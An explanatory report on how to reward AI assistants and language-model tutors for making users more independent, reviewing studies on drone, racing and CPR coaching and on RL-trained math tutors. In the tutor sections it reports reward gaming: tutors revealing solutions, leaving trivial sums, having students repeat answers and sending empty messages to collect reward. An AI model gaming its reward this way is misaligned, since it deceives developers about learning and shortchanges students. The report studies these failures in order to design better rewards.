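Unlike people on a training course, who expect to be assessed, the office worker came for a formula and never agreed to take a test. If the assistant suddenly refused to help, her report might be late. Agreeing to a service's terms also doesn't mean agreeing to an experiment, and *LearnAdapt Praxis* says that research on its users would need separate consent.

Her tasks also change. One week she needs a lookup formula and the next a chart, so a better result in the second week may only mean that charts are easier. The board-game study dealt with this by using puzzles that relied on the same strategic idea but had different best moves. A language model could write similar variants of the worker's broken formula, but somebody would have to check that they were equally hard. If half the users got version A first and version B last, and the other half got the reverse,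 any difference in difficulty would cancel out on average.

Privacy is another problem. To connect a reply in week one with a test in week six, the developer has to keep the worker's conversations until the test and link them to her results. Her employer might want to know which staff can't do their jobs without AI. If she suspected her employer could see her score, she would have good reason to refuse the test or get outside help with it.

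### The missing comparison with people who have no AI

To tell whether a worker is dependent, we need to know how well she would have done without the assistant, and even a perfect test of her doesn't measure that. In the logic-puzzle study, people who never used AI improved from 2.03 to 3.86 objects a minute with practice alone. An assistant could be rewarded for that kind of improvement even if it slowed the improvement down.

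A comparison group can also keep researchers from mistaking the loss of an AI's help for dependence on it. Karny, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with AI Assistance*, had 189 people play a game in which they tried to catch moving objects. Some had AI suggestions for the first eight minutes but not for the next eight. Their scores fell when the suggestions stopped, but only to about the level of people who had never had any. The drop came from losing the AI's contribution, and there was no sign that the players had lost or gained skill.

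Such comparison groups are becoming harder to find. In August 2025, METR, which evaluates AI systems, began a study to measure how much AI speeds up experienced software developers (METR, 2026). The 57 developers submitted more than 800 of their own tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

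METR concluded that its data were only very weak evidence of how much time AI saved. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. The study measured speed, but a test of independence would have the same problem, because the people most reliant on an assistant are likely to be the ones who refuse to go without it. A test of volunteers would therefore make users look more independent than they are.

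### Making the measure harder to game

Some of these problems have practical remedies, though none removes every opportunity for gaming.

The developer can measure a user's baseline score before the assistant gives any help and never update it. The assistant can then raise her measured gain only by raising her final score, and spreading the teaching over several months no longer increases the reward. A separate system should choose when to test her and which problems to use. A fixed baseline works best for a new skill. Someone who has already used assistants for years has no score from before she had help, and even a new user may have learned her habits from another product.

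The developer can also withdraw help at random. With the worker's agreement, the assistant would occasionally ask her to try a repair herself, record her attempt, and then help as usual so that the report still went out. Random timing keeps the assistant from preparing her just before a test. The random choice should come after she has brought the problem, because otherwise she might hold back the hard ones, as developers in METR's study did.

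One short attempt every few weeks provides little information about one person, but results pooled across many users can show how an assistant affects independent performance. Suppose a developer randomly gives 1,000 users one version and 1,000 users another, tests each person once, and about half of them succeed. The margin of error for the difference between the versions would be about 4 percentage points, just small enough to detect a loss like the 6-point gap in the second fraction experiment.

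Comparing two versions in this way shows which one leaves people more capable, without needing a group that doesn't use AI. But both versions could be making people dependent. To check this, the developer would have to pay some people to go without AI for a while. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay for a similar purpose.

People who skip the unaided attempt have to stay in the results. Otherwise, an assistant could raise the average by annoying weaker users until they skipped it. Counting each skipped attempt as a failure removes that incentive, but it also penalizes the assistant when people skip because they are busy.

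The last remedy is to keep the test problems hidden from the assistant. A separate system would regularly write new ones and return only an overall score, so that training couldn't favor an assistant that taught people the answers. The problems should also include faults that need different repairs, so that adding dollar signs everywhere would fix some formulas and break others.

The assistant could still advise the worker to save a working formula in a note and copy it next time. Whether this counts as gaming depends on what the developer wants. If the developer wants her to produce the report without the assistant, a note is a good solution, and the test should let her use it. If the developer wants her to understand the fault, the test needs a problem that her note doesn't cover.

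## How can a reward for independence be written down?

To reward an assistant for making users more independent, a developer needs a formula that turns users' unaided performance into a reward. Researchers have written such formulas and tested them on people in shared control, where a person and a computer steer a vehicle or drone together. The learner moves the wheel or stick, the computer calculates what an expert would do, and the vehicle follows a mixture of the two. A program can then adjust the amount of help by changing the mixture, and a few minutes of steering alone show what the learner can do without it.

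The simplest reward is the improvement between two unaided attempts. *Optimizing a Scaffold to Guide Motor Skill Learning* (Heitkamp, Krieger and colleagues, 2022) tried this with ten people, who learned to turn a knob by exactly 90 degrees without seeing it. Each person made one turn without guidance, one with a randomly chosen level of visual guidance, and another without guidance. The four levels ranged from no guidance to a progress bar that changed color near the target and indicated success. The reward was the drop in error between the two unaided turns, so if someone was 20 degrees off before the guided turn and 8 degrees off after it, the reward was 12.

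The researchers expected the trained policy to give less guidance as people got closer to 90 degrees. Instead, it gave the highest level most often. It had only about 700 turns to learn from, which was probably too few. The formula also does nothing to favor fading. It doesn't penalize guidance, and the next unaided turn follows immediately, so giving less help earns more reward only if it produces a bigger improvement on the very next attempt.

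### The Value of Independence

In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) wrote a reward that accounts for effects further into the future. Their system, Learning to Coach, teaches people to fly a simulated racing drone through a series of gates while seeing only the view from its camera.

They treat coaching as a game between two players with different rewards. The learner's reward is how well the drone flies now, with help included. A learner who only cares about this lap will happily let the coach do most of the flying. The coach's reward, which the researchers call the Value of Independence, is how well the learner would do from this moment on if the coach stopped helping:

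Value of Independence = E[r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + …], with the coach's help at zero from now on

- r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the task rewards at each coming step, such as points for passing a gate, when the learner flies alone.
- γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, so it sets the horizon.
- E means the average over all the ways the flight could go, given where the drone is now and how skilled the learner is.

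Suppose every gate earns 1 point, a crash ends the flight, and γ is 0.9 per gate. A learner who gets through each gate alone half the time has a Value of Independence of 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5² + 0.9² × 0.5³ + ..., or about 0.91. If practice raises her success rate to 80%, the value rises to about 2.86. A coach that flew her through every gate without a crash would produce a total of 10 in both cases, so her assisted score wouldn't show that she had improved.

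### Why the value is costly to estimate

The reward depends on how the drone would have flown without the coach's help, which researchers call a counterfactual. The coach is helping during training, so the records show only how the drone flew with help.

In a simulator, a developer could estimate how a flight would go without help by copying it at a given moment, switching off the help in the copy, and letting the copy continue. Luck affects each flight, so each estimate would need several copies. The drone's controller makes 50 decisions a second, or 3,000 a minute, so running 20 copies from each decision would mean 60,000 extra flights for one minute of training.

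A real person can't fly the same moment both with and without help, so the two can't be compared directly. Trying without help also teaches the person something, which changes the skill the attempt is meant to measure.

### Rewarding the change in skill

Wang and colleagues therefore use a substitute. They give the learner a skill level from 0 for a complete beginner to 1 for an expert, and reward the coach for each change in it:

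Reward = skill now − skill one step ago

If the learner's skill rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the coach receives a reward of 0.1. If it later reaches 0.5, the coach receives another 0.1, so the total reward of 0.2 equals the learner's overall improvement. This is easy to calculate in training because models simulate the students and the program tracks each one's skill. With a real person, the coach has to rely on an estimate of skill.

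Wang and colleagues prove that this substitute ranks two coaches in the same order as the Value of Independence if two conditions hold. First, more skill must never make the learner worse, on average, at flying alone. Second, one coach must be at least as likely as the other to move the learner up a level, whatever her current level. That coach then achieves at least as high a total Value of Independence.

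The proof averages the value over a fixed set of starting positions, such as the start of an unaided lap. Without this average, the value in the original formula would depend on the drone's position as well as the learner's skill, so a coach could raise it by steering toward an easy stretch of the course where even a beginner would do well.

If one coach is better for beginners and the other for advanced learners, the proof doesn't show which is better overall. It also assumes that skill never falls, although skill can fall in the training model. Wang and colleagues say that extra conditions could extend the proof to that case. In both the proof and the training model, skill changes only when the learner succeeds or fails at something, so neither includes forgetting between sessions.

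### Where the fading comes from

Learning to Coach has no rule requiring help to decrease. Any fading comes from how the simulated students learn, which the researchers specified in advance.

A simulated student chooses actions close to the expert's, with random errors that shrink as skill rises. The student may move up a level after a success or a failure. The chance after a success is highest for beginners, while the chance after a failure is highest for advanced learners, on the theory that they learn more from their mistakes. The researchers varied these probabilities between training runs so that the coach would train with both faster and slower learners.

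Suppose a beginner moves up after 30% of successes and 5% of failures. Help that raises her success rate from 20% to 90% also raises her chance of moving up from 10% to 27.5%, so the coach should help. Now suppose an advanced learner moves up after 10% of successes and 20% of failures. Help that raises his success rate from 60% to 95% lowers his chance of moving up from 14% to 10.5%, so the coach should hold back.

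A coach trained on such students will learn to fade its help, mainly because the researchers assumed that advanced learners learn more from failure. If real people learn differently, the reward will favor the wrong pattern of help, and the proof can't reveal this because it assumes the learning model is correct.

The model assumes that a student's chance of improving after a success depends on her skill but not on who did the flying. A beginner would then learn as much when the expert steers through a gate as when she steers through it herself. This assumption looks especially doubtful because much of the research on AI help suggests otherwise, including the trials in which people copied answers and then did worse alone.

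### How the coach mixes its control with the learner's

The coach doesn't fly the drone itself. Wang and colleagues first trained an expert policy that could race well, then froze it. The coach only decides how much weight the expert's command gets at each moment:

Command to the drone = λ × expert's command + (1 − λ) × learner's command

The learner has full control when λ is 0, and the expert does when it is 1. Suppose the expert would roll the drone at 20 degrees a second and the learner asks for 5. With λ at 0.6, the drone rolls at 14 degrees a second. With λ at 0.2, it rolls at 8, and the learner sees much more of the effect of her own mistake.

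The coach sets λ separately for rolling and for turning left or right, so it can leave one to the learner while helping with the other. It also changes λ during the lap. In the flights the researchers examined, beginners got more help than better pilots, and the amount changed sharply around the gates, where a mistake causes a crash.

Training ran 4,096 simulated drones at once for about six and a half hours on one graphics card, which provided far more practice than real learners could have.

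The coach times how long a real person takes to reach each gate and uses this to update its estimate of their skill on that part of the course. A fast time with help is poor evidence of skill, and so is a correct answer that the assistant supplied. The coach therefore has the learner fly one lap alone after every three coached laps and uses that lap to update its estimate.

### The drone-racing study

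Wang and colleagues tested the coach on 33 people, most of whom had never flown a drone. Each person flew two laps alone, trained for 15 laps over about 40 minutes, and then flew two more laps alone. The course had 12 gates in a figure eight. The researchers made the task manageable by having the computer control speed and forward tilt, so people only steered.

The researchers randomly assigned 11 people to each of three coaches. Learning to Coach used the policy described above. Rule-based fading reduced help over the session according to a hand-written rule. Minimal intervention changed the learner's commands as little as possible while still avoiding crashes and finishing the course, so its goal was limited to the current lap. All three gave the same kinds of spoken advice and on-screen cues.

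| Coach | Change in lap time, flying alone | Change in failures per lap, flying alone |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to Coach | −27.9% | −3.52 |
| Rule-based fading | −11.3% | −2.00 |
| Minimal intervention | −6.2% | −1.11 |

A failure here means hitting something or taking too long to reach the next gate. The Learning to Coach group improved significantly on both measures, the rule-based group only on failures, and the minimal-intervention group on neither.

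However, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, with p-values from 0.09 to 0.16 in the four comparisons between Learning to Coach and the other two coaches. A p-value of 0.09 means that if two coaches were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up about 9% of the time. The paper's abstract overstates the result by reporting significant gains over the other coaches. One group can improve significantly while another doesn't, even when the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

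All four comparisons favored Learning to Coach, and the estimated effects were fairly large, so a bigger study might well confirm them. It would also need a fourth group that flies without a coach. Everyone in this study had an AI coach, so we can't tell whether any of the coaches taught people more than they would have learned from flying 15 laps alone.

### Fading by rule

The rule-based coach came from an earlier study of car racing, which did include people who practiced alone. In *Cyber Racing Coach*, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2025) had 48 people steer a simulated race car while a motor in the steering wheel applied the computer's corrections. They set help on a scale from 100, where the computer cancels out the driver's force on the wheel, to 0, where the driver feels only the road.

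After each lap, the program compared the driver's score with a pass mark of 90 out of 100. It lowered the help by 1.5 for every point above the mark, up to 15, and raised it by 0.8 for every point below, up to 25. A score of 96 would lower the help on the next lap by 9, and a score of 70 would raise it by 16. The program then pulled the result toward a planned S-shaped curve and kept it within upper and lower limits. After lap 23 of 25, help was always zero.

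In this scheme, the driver's score affects the help on the next lap, much as in the contingent shift rule. Wang and colleagues therefore aren't quite right to describe the scheme as a fixed rule that ignores the learner's skill, but its limits do eventually force the help down, whether or not the driver is ready.

Shen and colleagues compared fading help with full help and with no help. Everyone drove eight laps alone before training and eight more after a ten-minute break. The table gives average scores.

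| Help during training | Before, alone | Last training laps | After, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | About 70 | 68 |
| Full | 39 | About 95 | 63 |
| Fading | 50 | About 85 | 87 |

The group with fading help did significantly better after training than both other groups, and its drivers completed every test lap. The full-help group scored highest in training but lowest when driving without help, so a reward based on training scores would have favored the method with the worst result.

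The fading group also started with the highest score. The starting differences weren't significant, but they account for part of the gap at the end. The fading group gained 37 points, compared with 25 for people who practiced alone and 24 for people with full help.

Oddly, the full-help group improved as much as the group that drove every lap unaided. They may have learned the racing line by feeling the wheel move, as beginners learn from worked examples. They may also just have benefited from the eight laps before training. Shen and colleagues think the sudden loss of help confused these drivers. If so, the test understates what they had learned. A group with constant moderate help would have shown whether the gradual reduction mattered or only the smaller total amount of help.

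Rule-based fading did much better here than in drone racing. One reason may be that Shen and colleagues tuned their curves in pilot studies of this task. Wang and colleagues applied the rule to drone racing with as few changes as possible and used it over 15 laps instead of 25, so their study may not show what a well-tuned rule could do.

### Bragg and Brunskill's bumpers

The idea of building learning into shared control is older than either system. In *Fake It Till You Make It* (2020), Bragg and Brunskill argued that designers of assistants should consider both how well users perform and what they learn. They used the term "learning-compatible performance support" for help that serves both aims, and proposed an algorithm for it called Stochastic Q Bumpers.

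The name refers to Q-values, which estimate the total reward that will follow from each possible action. According to *Proximal State Nudging*, the algorithm compares the Q-value of the learner's action with that of the expert's. If the difference is small, the learner's action goes ahead. If it exceeds a threshold, the algorithm may substitute the expert's action, and is more likely to do so as the difference grows. For example, it would usually allow a slightly late turn, so the learner could see what it led to, but would usually replace a turn into a wall.

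*Fake It Till You Make It* reports much better learning with high levels of support in several tasks, including a complex flight control task. But the learners were simulated, and the method assumes that learners update their Q-values as a reinforcement learning program does. It also needs accurate Q-values for the expert, which are hard to get for complicated tasks. The method allows small mistakes but can't identify which ones are worth making.

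### Finding what a learner is ready to learn

Later work tried to estimate this by comparing how people perform with and without help. The idea comes from Vygotsky's zone of proximal development.

In *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025) used the gap to choose which of three driving skills a person should practice: steering, braking or using the throttle. Each person drove on a simulated race track, first alone and then with a computer providing 80% of the control. The method picked the skill where help moved the person's driving furthest toward an expert's, compared with driving alone. With this level of help, its choices matched a professional racing coach's more than 90% of the time.

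The researchers then gave 30 people five minutes of practice. Half practiced alone. The other half were coached, with full control of the chosen skill while the computer mostly handled the other two. When both groups then drove without help, the coached group's lap times had fallen by 29 seconds on average, compared with 11 seconds for the group that practiced alone. The coached group also drove more smoothly and left its lane less often, and all three differences were significant.

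Nobody practiced a skill chosen at random, so the study can't separate the benefit of picking the right skill from the benefit of concentrating on any one skill. It does give another reason not to reward an assistant for how helpful it feels. One learner struggled during the coaching and didn't feel any better at steering, but was convinced afterwards that their steering had improved.

Proximal State Nudging applies the same idea to particular situations, such as entering a tight turn at high speed. It gives each situation a learnability score:

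Learnability = expected reward with help − expected reward without help

The program rescales this to between 0 and 1. The score is low if a learner does well either way, because the situation is too easy, or if she does badly either way, because it's too hard.

The program then considers several routes that the car could take next and gives each a joint score:

Joint score = w₁ × average learnability along the route + w₂ × task reward

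The two weights set the balance between learning and driving well now, and the researchers set both to 0.5. Suppose a wide approach to a turn has an average learnability of 0.8 and a task reward of 0.5, while a safer line has 0.2 and 0.9. The wide approach has the higher weighted sum, 0.65 to 0.55, so the program nudges the driver toward it. If w₁, the weight on learnability, were zero, the program would choose the safer line.

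The program also reduces its help where learnability is high, even though a large gap means that help makes a big difference there. If the usual level of help is 0.8 and learnability is 0.75, help drops to 0.8 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.2. The reasoning is that people can learn from a result only if they can tell that their own actions caused it.

The score can mislead when the helper is very good. If the computer does 80% of the driving, it may get a beginner through a turn that is far beyond her. The gap is then large, so the score rates the turn as highly learnable. The score measures how much the help adds, which matches what the learner is ready to learn only if the help can't do the job by itself. A chat assistant that can fix any spreadsheet formula would make the hardest problem look like the best one to learn from.

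### The two driving studies

*Proximal State Nudging* first tested its method on simulated students learning to land a spacecraft in a simple computer game. Students trained with it landed better on their own than those trained with Bragg and Brunskill's method, with ordinary shared control or with no help.

Two studies followed, each with 30 people in three groups of 10. In the racing study, people drove two laps alone, two practice laps, and two more alone. In the parking study, the task was to park between two cars. People did this twice alone, practiced four times, and then parked four more times alone, two of them from an unfamiliar starting angle. In each study, one group practiced with Proximal State Nudging, one with ordinary blended control, where the computer always supplied 80% of the input, and one without help. The table compares the Proximal State Nudging group with the other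 two.

| | Against blended control | Against practice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Racing: gain in lap time | About 5 times larger | Significantly smaller |
| Racing: gain in similarity to an expert's driving | Larger, not significant | Significantly larger |
| Racing: gain in smoothness | Larger, not significant | Significantly larger |
| Racing: collisions during practice | Both low | Less than half as many |
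| Parking: gains in time and collisions | Larger, mainly significant from the unfamiliar angle | Larger, mainly significant from the unfamiliar angle |
| Parking: collisions during practice | Significantly more | Less than 60% as many |

According to the paper's summary, the method produced gains up to seven times larger than blended control did, with 50% fewer collisions than practice alone. Both figures are accurate, but each comes from the comparison most favorable to the method. The sevenfold gain is for parking from the unfamiliar angle. Gains can also easily look many times larger when the other group barely improved.

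The most awkward result is that practice alone worked significantly better for lap time, even though people had been told to finish each lap as quickly as possible. The researchers suggest that people who practiced alone concentrated on speed and neglected smooth control. That's plausible, but then which method looks better depends on which unaided measure a developer puts in the reward. A developer who rewarded only lap time would have concluded that it was best to give no assistance. The method's clearer benefit was safety, since people using it crashed less during practice and still learned.

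The studies also tested less than the full method. The program calculated learnability in advance from data on other beginners, including 17 who parked from eight different positions, and kept it fixed for the whole hour. Help therefore varied from one place to another but didn't decrease as a driver improved. In the parking study, the researchers also set the task reward to a constant, so the joint score depended only on learnability and involved no trade-off with good parking.

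### When to measure the reward

All of these studies tested people within minutes of training, which may have put fading at a disadvantage. In *From Scaffolding to Internalization* (2026), people learned CPR chest compressions with visual cues and physical guidance. In a test right afterwards, people who had kept full help were slightly more accurate than those whose help had faded (0.818 against 0.785 for compression depth). In a later test, the fading group did significantly better on both depth and rate.

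A system rewarded for results on the first test would have learned to keep giving full help, while one rewarded for results on the later test would have learned to fade it.

### Why conversation is harder

*Proximal State Nudging* suggests extending its method to AI-assisted coding, and Wang and colleagues propose their approach for coding agents. Racing has several features that would be hard to reproduce in coding.

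A person learning to race practices one fairly narrow skill that is easy to score, because lap times and crashes are easy to record and everyone agrees that faster laps are better. The office worker's report depends on several skills, and no number in it shows which ones she used.

The worker also gets far less practice than the drone pilots, because she runs into her lookup fault only once a week. The pilots flew through the same 12 gates 15 times in 40 minutes, so the coach could try something, see the effect and adjust.

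Shared control needs an expert policy that can supply the right action at every moment. A language model can serve as that policy when the task is fixing a broken formula. This is much harder for a task such as planning a project or writing a difficult email, where two experts might do quite different things and both be right.

Even with an expert available, an assistant can't mix its answer with the user's the way the drone coach mixes commands. A roll of 14 degrees a second is a sensible compromise between 20 and 5, but there is no useful midpoint between the spreadsheet ranges F2:G50 and $F$2:$G$50. For coding, *Proximal State Nudging* proposes varying the size of the contribution, from part of a line to a whole function. The assistant could then adjust how much it helps, though less finely than the drone coach can, and a single character may be the whole solution.

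The worker can also leave her formula entirely to the assistant, whereas the learners in these experiments had to keep operating the controls. Her report is due on Monday, so failure would have real consequences for her, unlike a crash in a simulator.

Simulating the students may be the biggest obstacle. Adding random errors to an expert's movements gives a crude but usable model of someone learning to steer. But the worker makes the same error every Monday for the same reason, so random errors don't describe her. To train an assistant for her, a developer would need a simulated student who misunderstands how ranges move, may or may not believe an explanation, and sometimes pastes in the answer without reading it.

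## What do language-model tutors learn when rewarded for what students can do alone?

Language-model tutors rewarded for what students can do alone have learned to explain less and ask students for their reasoning more often. But the tutor whose reward came closest to measuring independent performance also stopped asking students to work alone, because its training was limited to one problem at a time.

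Nearly all of this work is in mathematics, where a program can check answers. Nearly all of it also uses simulated students, because training takes thousands of conversations. Researchers have tried rewarding a tutor when the student gets the next answer right, when the student solves the tutored problem, and when the student solves a new problem without seeing what the tutor said.

### Rewarding a correct next answer

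Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, trained a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write replies that students would probably answer correctly. They took tutoring conversations about math word problems and collected several possible replies for each point in a conversation, one from the human tutor and the rest from language models. They then scored each reply:

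Score = 0.5 × predicted chance that the student's next answer is correct + 0.5 × quality rating

A separate model made the prediction by estimating the student's skills from the conversation so far. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the quality of replies using a list of good practices, such as identifying the mistake and holding back the final answer. When the scores of two replies differed by more than 0.1, training made the tutor more likely to write the higher-scoring one.

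On new conversations, the predicted chance of a correct answer was 65% after the trained tutor's replies, compared with 49% after GPT-4o's and 45% after the human tutors'. The trained tutor's quality ratings were about the same as GPT-4o's.

The tutor did this mainly by setting smaller tasks. In one problem, Chloe buys strawberries for $50 a dozen and sells them for $30 a half dozen, and the student forgot to subtract what she paid. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and told the student to recalculate the total. The trained tutor asked the student only to divide 50 by 2, which raised the predicted chance of a correct answer from 59% to 84%.

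A smaller step may well be right for a student who is stuck, but the prediction half of the score favors an easy question even when the student could manage a harder one. The quality rating doesn't measure whether the student could have done more. In the spreadsheet example, such a tutor could do everything except the last dollar sign and ask the office worker to type it. Scarlatos and colleagues tested the tutor without real students and left the study of longer-term learning to future work.

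### Rewarding success on the tutored problem

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) based the reward on the whole conversation. Their tutor, which later papers call TutorRL, discussed a math problem for up to 16 turns with a student simulated by another language model. The student then tried the same problem several times, and the share of correct attempts counted toward the tutor's reward.

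During these attempts, the student could still read everything the tutor had said, so the easiest way to earn the reward was to state the answer. The researchers therefore had other models judge each conversation, and subtracted a penalty if any judge found that the tutor had given away the solution or been unhelpful:

Reward = share of attempts solved − penalty (if a judge rejects the conversation)

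Whether training favors telling or hinting depends on the size of the penalty for telling the answer. Suppose the student solves 90% of attempts after being told the answer and 60% after hints. With a penalty of 0.25, the average reward is 0.65 for telling and 0.60 for hinting, so training favors telling. With a penalty of 0.50, the reward for telling falls to 0.40, so training favors hinting.

| Penalty | Rise in the student's solve rate | Conversations in which the tutor gave the solution |
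|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 points | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Without a penalty for revealing the solution, training tripled the share of conversations in which the tutor revealed it. Tutors trained with a low penalty also avoided it, for example by doing all the work and leaving the student a sum like "2+3=?". The results don't change smoothly with the penalty. A penalty of 1.25 led to more solved problems and fewer revealed solutions than 1.0, so a developer would have to train several tutors with different penalties and pick one.

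The rise in the solve rate may also reflect copying rather than learning, because a student model that copies the answer from the conversation scores as well as one that works it out. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring real learning would require a later test on different problems.

### Testing a new problem with the tutor's words hidden

Macina, Kapur and Sachan moved closer to such a test in *The Assistance Dilemma* (October 2026). Two of them had worked on TutorRL. They used their method, EDUARDO, to train tutors with 4 to 27 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The student was again Llama 3.1 8B, frozen so that its own parameters never changed.

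The reward is calculated as follows:

1. **A second version of each problem.** A language model rewrote 8,671 math problems with new numbers or a new story but the same method of solution. If the tutored problem asks for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, the test might ask for the sum of the prime factors of 34,034.
2. **Pre-test.** Before any tutoring, the student tries the second version 16 times. The share it solves is the starting score. The tutor never sees this score and can't lower it.
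3. **Conversation.** The tutor and the student discuss the first version, with at most 11 messages from the tutor.
4. **Masked post-test.** The program replaces each of the tutor's messages with the word "(hidden)". The student then tries the second version another 16 times, and can consult only what it wrote itself.
5. **Gain.** The program compares the two scores.

The program uses the normalized learning gain if the score rose, and otherwise the plain difference between the two scores, which avoids extreme negative values.

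Suppose the student solves 4 of 16 attempts before the conversation and 10 of 16 after it. The student's score rises from 0.25 to 0.625, which is half the possible rise, so the gain is 0.50. If the student solves only 2 of 16 afterwards, the gain is −0.125.

Hiding the tutor's messages is like letting a student take only their own notes into an exam. During her test, the office worker could read "the range moves because it has no dollar signs" only if she, rather than the assistant, had typed it.

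The tutor receives the gain only if the conversation also meets two conditions, which a judge model checks. Everything the tutor says must be correct, and it can't leave a student's mistake uncorrected. There must also be no solution handover. The tutor fails this condition if it does any of the following:

- states the final answer before the student has reached it
- names the key method before the student has tried anything
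- sets out the whole solution and leaves only arithmetic

Phrasing the key step as a question still counts as telling the student what to do, as in "What do you get when you factor out x?"

If the conversation fails either condition, the reward is −0.2, no matter how much the student improved. The program also reduces positive gains when the tutor's messages or private reasoning are too long.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had also tried replacing the whole reward with a fixed penalty. EDUARDO differs mainly in its test. In TutorRL's test, stating the answer could raise the tutor's reward, so the penalty had to outweigh that gain. In EDUARDO's test, the student solves a new problem with the tutor's words hidden, so stating the answer should bring little or no advantage, and Macina and colleagues could use the same penalty for tutors of every size.

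### Why tutors kept handing over solutions

To find out what each part of the reward does, Macina and colleagues trained the smallest tutor four times, once with the full reward and three times with one part missing. They then tested each tutor on 494 new problems. Separately, they used a scoring model to compare the tutors' replies with those of human teachers at the same point in a conversation.

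| Reward used in training | Simulated gain | Conversations with solution handover | Replies scored above the human teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two conditions | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Testing the tutored problem instead of a new one | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

The 13% figure isn't reliable. More than a quarter of that tutor's messages were empty, and an empty message can't give anything away.

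Removing the two conditions doubled how often the tutor gave away the solution, but the simulated gain barely changed (0.25 versus 0.23, well within the margin of error). The simulated gain therefore didn't distinguish a tutor that usually gave the solution from one that usually didn't, even though it was measured on a new problem with the tutor's words hidden.

The student can restate the tutor's solution in its next message, and that message stays visible in the test. During development, the researchers saw tutors exploit this by giving the answer and asking the student to repeat it. The student also improves a good deal just by attempting the first problem. Two older tutors, including TutorRL, handed over the solution in 83% to 93% of conversations by EDUARDO's strict definition, but still produced gains of 0.13 to 0.14. Some tutors in development sent messages with no content and were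 rewarded for what the student worked out alone. Without a comparison group, the reward also counted improvement that the tutor didn't cause.

The tutors kept handing over solutions because doing so produced the same gains as asking questions. For each problem, training runs 16 conversations and reinforces what the tutor did in those with above-average rewards. Suppose the tutor gives the solution in eight of them and asks questions in the other eight, and both approaches earn an average reward of 0.24. Training then doesn't consistently favor questions, so a model that starts with a habit of giving solutions will keep it. One of the untrained models handed over the solution in 98% of conversations. If giving the solution instead earns −0.2 while asking questions still earns 0.24, training favors questions.

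The reason to penalize the tutor for giving the solution has to come from research on people, who in several trials did worse alone after getting answers from an AI. If the simulated student does equally well either way, its results can't justify the penalty, so the rule against handover adds the finding about people to the reward.

But the rule may be too strict for beginners, who often learn more from a full worked example than from attempting a problem. EDUARDO's tutor can demonstrate a method on a different problem, but it can't start by showing how to solve the problem the student is working on. The researchers therefore decided part of the assistance dilemma themselves instead of leaving it to training.

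The ablation also has limits, which Macina and colleagues acknowledge. They trained only one tutor, of the smallest size, for each version of the reward. They removed both conditions together, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the rule against handover. Even when trained with the rule, the largest tutor gave the solution in 9% of conversations, the same as before training.

### More requests for justification

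The reward doesn't specify any teaching technique, so changes in the tutor's technique after training suggest which ones it favors. Macina and colleagues took 100 situations from real tutoring transcripts and ran the largest tutor on them before and after training, with another language model playing the student. A judge model sorted the tutor's messages into 13 types of teaching move.

| Teaching move | Before training | After training |
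|---|---|---|
| Asking a guiding question | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to justify something | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying an answer | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Affirming the student | 1.7% | 2.0% |

Explanations and answers became rarer largely because the rule against handover penalizes them. The rule doesn't specify what should replace them. The tutor could have used more analogies or broken problems into smaller pieces, but instead its requests for justification more than doubled.

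The hidden-words test probably explains this. Only the student's own words are kept for the test, and a reason helps more than an answer when the problem has different numbers. In one example, a student had to say which of two sequences was arithmetic. The trained tutor asked for the key difference between them, and the student explained that one adds two each time while the other multiplies by two. Before training, the model gave that explanation itself and told the student which button to click.

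This fits the earlier classroom research in which students learned more when they had to explain worked steps to themselves. But instructions alone can achieve much of the same effect. When the researchers told leading commercial models how they would be scored, those models pressed students to explain their reasoning more than the trained tutor did.

### No requests for independent work

Rewarding the tutor for what the student could do alone reduced requests for independent work to 0.0% of the tutor's moves. Macina and colleagues treat these requests as fading, because the tutor steps back and leaves the next piece of work to the student.

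They attribute this to the short horizon. Each training conversation covered one problem and ended with a test, whatever the tutor had done. Letting a student work alone might help two or three problems later, but the conversation was over by then, so the benefit didn't count toward the reward. Within a single problem, the tutor could get a higher reward by using its few messages to draw useful reasoning out of the student.

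The same thing could happen with the office worker if her assistant's reward came from a short test after each Monday's conversation. Training would favor whatever helped her most on that day's test. Leaving her to find the fault alone in week three might make her more capable by week six, but that improvement would come too late to count toward the week-three reward.

The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training the same tutor across several problems to see if the move comes back. The count also misses milder forms of fading, such as giving a vaguer hint after a success, so the tutor may have reduced its help without ever telling the student to work alone.

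### Training across several problems

A developer could give the tutor a chance to learn fading by having it work with a student on five problems that need the same skill, then testing the student on a sixth with all the tutor's messages hidden. The score on the sixth problem would count toward the reward for every message, including those about the first problem. If leaving the student alone with problem 3 led to a better score on problem 6, training could reinforce that choice.

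Independent work could help in two ways. First, it shows the tutor what the student can already do, so the tutor can use its remaining messages for something else. This could work even when the student is a frozen model. Second, practice strengthens the skill, as it did for the Dutch fifth-graders. A frozen model can't benefit in this way because practice doesn't change its parameters, and it carries only the text still in its context from one problem to the next.

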